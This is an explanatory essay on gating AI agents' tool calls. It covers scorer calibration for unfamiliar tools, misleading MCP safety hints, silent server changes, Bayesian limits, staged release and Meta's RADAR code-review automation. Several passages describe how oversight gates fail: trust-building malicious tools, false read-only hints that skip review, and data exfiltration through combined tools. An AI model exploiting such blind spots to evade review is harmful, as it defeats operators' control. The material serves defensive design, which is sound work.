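Each bracket is 1 if the action is of that kind and 0 otherwise. Reading a file has no term of its own, so it scores 0.1%. A new tool that refunds customers has no term either, so every refund also scores 0.1%. The score is low only because the regression contains no information about refunds.

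Recalibration can't supply that information. Doubling all the odds would raise the score for refunds to 0.2%, but it would also raise the score for reading a file. A separate correction for refunds would need labelled refunds, which the ordinary audit would collect slowly. If agents issue 50 refunds a week and 5% are harmful, 2.5 harmful refunds occur each week, but auditors who check one action in ten will find only about one every four weeks.

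A scorer built on a language model can make an informed guess from a new tool's description, but the mapping from its raw scores to probabilities was still fitted to data from other tools. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained scorers on 1,970 cases involving tools that behave normally at first and may cause harm later. They tested the scorers on 9,216 cases with unfamiliar kinds of tools. Their own scorer rejected 25.5% of harmless calls, up from 5.0%, and accepted 2.4% of harmful ones, down from 4.2%. A scorer based on BERT, an older language model, instead accepted 73.3% of harmful calls, up from 8.0%.

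The unfamiliar cases came from other benchmarks, so the new tools may not explain the whole change. Still, an operator can't assume that a scorer will overestimate risk rather than underestimate it when a tool is new.

### Four kinds of novelty

A tool can be new to the score even if agents have used it for years.

| What is new | Example | How to recognize it | Where recognition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
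| The tool | Agents get a refund tool | Its name isn't in the inventory | A general-purpose tool runs a new program |
| The tool's behavior | An update changes a default setting | Its version or definition changes | Only the code on a remote server changes |
| The kind of task | Agents email contracts instead of meeting notes | The action is far from all labelled actions | The record omits what makes the task different |
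| The combination of steps | An agent reads payroll data, then posts to a forum | The sequence of side-effect classes is new | The classes are too broad |

An inventory should list each tool's version, side-effect class and number of labelled calls. For general-purpose tools, it should also list the programs and web addresses that agents access through them. Otherwise, when an agent runs a newly installed program through the shell, the log would show only the familiar name "shell".

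Changes in a known tool's behavior are harder to notice. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for programs, called servers, that offer tools to agents. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of GitHub's server. If an agent creates a code repository without specifying whether it should be private, version 1.4 makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. A company that went back to version 1.3 because of a bug could start publishing code through calls that were harmless under version 1.4.

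An operator can detect such a change by recording each tool's version and a hash of its definition. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the name, description or input fields changes. The operator has to keep these records itself because the MCP registry, a public list of servers, doesn't store versions of tool definitions (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026).

The hash should cover the tool's whole definition. *SchemaCaps* (2026) tested a file-reading tool that lost a restriction and gained an option to send data to a web address but kept the same name and description. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building agents, gave no warning under its default settings. A security scanner that hashed only tool descriptions also missed this kind of change.

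Even a complete hash misses changes in the code behind the definition. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same test calls to tools on 16 servers for 77 days. Seven tools began to give different responses, though not necessarily harmful ones, but every server's recorded version stayed the same, so a version check would have missed all seven. An operator can look for such changes by repeating harmless test calls and comparing the responses. These tests should cover every tool, because *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found that checking only the tools with a history of changes leaves too many others unchecked.

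To recognize a new kind of task, the operator can measure how far each action is from the labelled ones. Software turns the user's request and the tool call into a list of numbers, then finds the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest labelled action. The gate can treat an action as unfamiliar if its distance is greater than that of 99% of actions at launch. This rule would flag about 200 of the company's 20,000 unreviewed actions each week even if nothing had changed. It would also miss differences that the numbers don't capture. For example, if the record holds only the tool, the recipient and the message length, a contract may look the same as a lunch invitation.

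New combinations of tools are hard to handle because there are so many. Forty tools allow 64,000 possible three-step sequences, so agents would produce new ones every day. Grouping the tools into four side-effect classes reduces this to 64, few enough to track, but an operator who looks only at classes can miss a dangerous combination. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) cites the programmer Simon Willison's warning that an attacker can steal data when one agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information outside. Private files and untrusted web pages would both be classed as "read only", so the operator should record them separately.

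### How far to trust a tool's description

The quickest way to assign a side-effect class is to rely on the tool's own description. MCP servers can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, covering whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside systems. Under the standard, a tool with no hints is treated as the worst case on all four. But a server can attach false hints, so applications that follow the standard trust hints only from servers they trust.

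Many tools have no useful hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted hints on 98,291 tools. Most tools had at least one, but a single publisher, which fills in all four hints on every tool, accounted for 45% of the total. Only 12.9% of the tools could change something and also had a hint about whether the change was destructive.

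An accurate hint can also mislead. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. A tool that buys a non-refundable ticket or emails a customer list only adds something, so its maker could honestly label it non-destructive, even though nobody can undo the effect. Trofimov and Novikov point out that none of the hints covers how to reverse an effect.

Descriptions in ordinary language have similar problems. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare tools' descriptions with their code. Of 17,030 usable descriptions, 1,907 (11.2%) didn't match the code. According to its description, one tool asked the user before placing a financial order, but its code placed the order immediately. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, such as uploading a document when the description specified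 local processing. Developers can cause these mismatches unintentionally, by changing the code and forgetting to update the description.

Just 8.3% of servers accounted for 60.3% of the mismatches, so one inaccurate tool description is a good reason to check the server's other tools.

Some destructive tools also have hints that mark them as safe. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 open-source applications that run agents. By default, no person had to approve the call in 60.7% of the pairs. If every application asked the user for approval unless a tool's hints marked it as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%, leaving only pairs in which the destructive tool is marked read-only or non-destructive.

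False hints can affect deployed gates too. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex uses tools' hints or the user's settings to decide which MCP calls need approval. If a harmful tool's hint falsely marks it as read-only, its calls may never reach the automated reviewer.

An operator should act on a hint that a tool is dangerous, but verify a hint that it is safe before relying on it. Before accepting that a tool only reads data, an engineer can inspect its code, run it in a sandbox or restrict its permissions. Restricting permissions is the most reliable option because it works even when the tool's description is wrong.

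### Borrowing an estimate from similar tools

Once the company knows a tool's side-effect class, it can use the record of similar tools as a starting point. Suppose it adds a tool for updating customer records, and 0.5% of calls to its existing tools of this kind are harmful. It can express this expectation as a Beta(1,199) prior, which acts like one harmful call among 200 earlier ones. If auditors then check n calls and find k harmful, the estimate is

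(1 + k) / (200 + n).

The table gives the estimates after 300 audited calls, each with an upper bound. If the prior is right, the company can be 95% sure the true rate is no higher than that bound.

| Harmful calls found in 300 | Estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| No calls audited yet | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 2.4% |

The prior is worth 200 calls only if the existing tools have similar rates of harm. If their rates have mean m and standard deviation s, the number of calls the prior is worth is

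m(1 − m)/s² − 1.

If the mean m and standard deviation s are both 0.5%, the prior is worth about 200 calls. But a mean of 0.5% could also come from ten tools used equally often, nine of them harmless and one with a rate of 5%. The standard deviation is then 1.5%, and the prior is worth only about 21 calls.

There is some evidence that grouping by function works for unseen tools. Rahman and colleagues fitted their separate thresholds for argument roles on three groups of tools, then tested them on a fourth group with different tools and argument names. For recipients and other targets, the thresholds stayed within a 2% risk budget in all 24 combinations of model and tool group, compared with 14 for a simpler method with one fixed threshold. However, all the tools came from one benchmark.

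A wrong grouping can hide a dangerous tool for a long time. Suppose the company adds a "merge contacts" tool and groups it with the record-updating tools, but it combines two records and permanently deletes one of them, and 2% of its calls do harm. After 50 audited calls, auditors will have found one harmful call on average, which puts the estimate at 2/250, or 0.8%. That is below the 1% review threshold, so the gate would let the calls through. Each would cost $4 on average, while a review costs $2. Even after 300 audited calls, six of them harmful, the estimate is only 1.4%.

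If the company had instead used a prior from deletions, with a mean of 6.4% and a weight of 50 calls, the estimate after 50 calls would be 4.2%. This is too high, but it would lead to unnecessary reviews rather than let harmful calls through without review. When a tool's class is uncertain, the company should start with the more dangerous one. It should also recheck the class if the tool does much worse than expected. For example, only about one tool in 20 from the right class would produce six or more harmful calls in 300.

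### What 300 quiet calls can't show

Without a prior, the company can still put a limit on the rate of harm. If each call has probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 quiet calls, the limit is about 1%, just low enough to meet the company's usual review threshold.

Three hundred harmless calls are too few to rule out rare, irreversible harm. For a deletion that would cost $20,000, the review threshold is a 0.01% chance of harm. If a tool's true rate is ten times that, or 0.1%, the average call costs $20, but there is still a 74% chance that the first 300 calls will cause no harm. To bring the upper limit on the harm rate down to 0.01%, auditors would need to check about 30,000 calls and find no harm, which would take more than 11 years at 50 calls a week. With the Beta(1,199)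 prior, even the estimated rate would stay above 0.01% until auditors had checked 9,800 harmless calls.

The limit also assumes that the calls are independent. If the 300 calls came from 30 runs, and the calls in each run were either all harmful or all harmless, they would provide only as much evidence as 30 calls, and the limit would be 9.5%. Rahman and colleagues could not set a separate threshold for credentials because they had too few of them. Even after combining six models, they had only about 91, and about 300 are needed to support a 1% limit with 95% confidence.

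Early calls may also be easier or safer than later ones. A company might first try a refund tool on small orders and use it for large ones months later. The tools in *Trust No Tool* are a more extreme case, because their makers designed them to build trust before doing harm.

Auditors can learn more from early calls if they also look for odd responses, such as a tool returning a different record from the one requested. When a scorer in that study received only the final call, it accepted 4.5% of harmful calls but rejected 89.0% of harmless ones. When it also received evidence from earlier calls, it accepted about the same share of harmful calls but rejected only 18.8% of harmless ones. A tool that gave no odd responses in earlier calls would be harder to detect.

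### Releasing a tool in stages

The company can combine these steps into a staged release for tools whose harm is usually limited.

| Stage | Condition for entering | What happens to calls | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | The tool is new or its inputs or version have changed | A person approves every call | 10 |
| Trial | An engineer has confirmed the side-effect class, and the estimate is below 1% | The gate allows calls, and auditors check all of them | 20 |
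| Limited | 300 calls have final labels, and the 95% upper limit is below 1% | The gate uses the estimate as the score, and auditors check a quarter of calls | 200 |
| Normal | The company has refitted and tested the score with the tool's labels | The gate scores calls as usual | None |

With the Beta(1,199) prior, a tool can move from trial to limited use if auditors find at most one harmful call in 300. The daily call limits matter because final labels take 30 days to arrive. A tool with a 5% rate of harmful calls would cost $200 a day at 20 calls a day and $10,000 at 1,000.

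Tools that can cause severe, irreversible harm should stay in the first stage or be on the list of prohibited actions. Sometimes an engineer can make the harm reversible instead. If the "merge contacts" tool kept the deleted record for 60 days, the company could restore it after most mistakes, and the tool could then go through the other stages.

The gate can treat an unfamiliar task or combination in a similar way, returning the familiar tool to an earlier stage only for that kind of work. For example, the email tool could remain in normal use for meeting notes while a person approves each contract.

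### RADAR at Meta

Meta uses a staged system of this kind, called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), to decide whether a proposed code change, or diff, can skip human review (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). Over the previous year, changes per developer had risen by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and reviewers were falling behind.

For most AI-written changes, RADAR first applies fixed rules. It then checks the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's ranking of how likely the change is to cause a failure in a live service. Finally, a language model reviews the code and must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that the change is safe.

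The Diff Risk Score is a percentile, not a probability. By default, an automated source can skip review only for changes in the lowest-risk 20%, but sources with a proven record can skip it for the lowest-risk 50%. One Meta organization set its threshold for automated changes so loosely that the score hardly filters them, and relies on the language model instead.

Many of these sources are runbooks, which are prewritten prompts for one kind of change, such as removing unused code. A runbook's changes can skip review only after the runbook has a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reversals, few rejections by human reviewers and a minimum number of completed changes. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or affect sensitive code, and can pause automation after an incident. Approved changes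 from automated sources wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

The strength of a 60-day record depends on how many changes it contains. For a runbook with 10 changes a day, 600 changes without an incident put the 95% limit at about 0.5%. At 2,000 a day, the limit would be 0.0025%. If people reviewed those changes, the record reflects the risk with review, which may be lower than the risk without it. Meta's check on rejections helps because it counts some of the bad changes that reviewers stopped.

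RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and completed 331,720 of them. Meta relaxed a threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automation without reducing safety, but they give neither the earlier approval rate nor separate incident rates for the two periods. The most useful figure would be the incident rate for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which the new threshold let through.

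Changes reviewed by RADAR caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and people reversed them a third as often. But RADAR receives changes that Meta has selected for low risk, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents under any kind of review. In one example in the paper, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. The incident rate for the other 90%, relative to the riskiest 10%, is then

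(0.40 / 0.90) / (0.60 / 0.10) ≈ 0.074,

or about one fourteenth. Sorting the changes produces this difference without making any of them safer.

More relevantly, experts examined the incidents and judged that human review would not have caught any of them. Meta could test this directly by sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results.

The record is good evidence that staged release can work on a large scale for code changes, which people can test beforehand and usually reverse. It is weaker evidence for refunds or messages to customers.

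### The cost of caution

Requiring a person to approve every unfamiliar action can quickly overload reviewers. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, asking the user unless a tool's hints marked it as safe greatly reduced unapproved destructive calls. But it also meant that users had to approve the call in 82.6% of harmless pairs, up from 32.5%. These pairs involved tools that an automated search had wrongly flagged as possibly destructive.

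Suppose the invented company adds five tools a month, each called 50 times a week, and a person approves every call to a new tool until 300 of its calls have final labels. Each tool would need about ten weeks of review, so about 12 tools would be under review at any time, adding about 600 reviews a week to the existing 500.

For tools that can do only limited harm, this work may cost more than it saves. Reviewing 300 calls to a record-updating tool costs $600. If 0.5% of the calls are harmful, perfect reviewers would prevent only $300 of damage. If the tool is really like "merge contacts", where 2% of calls are harmful, they would prevent $1,200. Reviewing every call is worthwhile only if there is at least a one in three chance that the company has put the tool in the wrong class. Shi and colleagues found that undeclared side effects were the main problem in only about 3% of the tools they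 checked. Once an engineer has confirmed the class, the trial stage, with a daily limit and full audits, is usually the better choice.

Updates to existing tools add to the load. In *SchemaCaps*, requiring new approval whenever any part of a tool's definition changed led to 2,004 requests, 807 of them for changes to the description or title alone. Ignoring those would eliminate 40% of the requests, but a server's owner could change a tool's behavior and its description at the same time. A reasonable compromise is to audit more calls after a change in wording and to hold calls only when the inputs or version change.

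Another way to reduce reviews is to limit what a tool can do. OpenAI advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, for example by letting the agent write to one extra folder or run one specific test command. It warns against broad permissions, such as allowing every Python command, because they can remove the protection the reviewer is meant to provide.

Reviewers can then concentrate on tools that could cause severe harm. If a harmful call would cost $20,000, a provisional 0.5% chance of harm gives an expected loss of $100 per call. A $2 review is worth its cost even if reviewers catch only one in 20 harmful calls.
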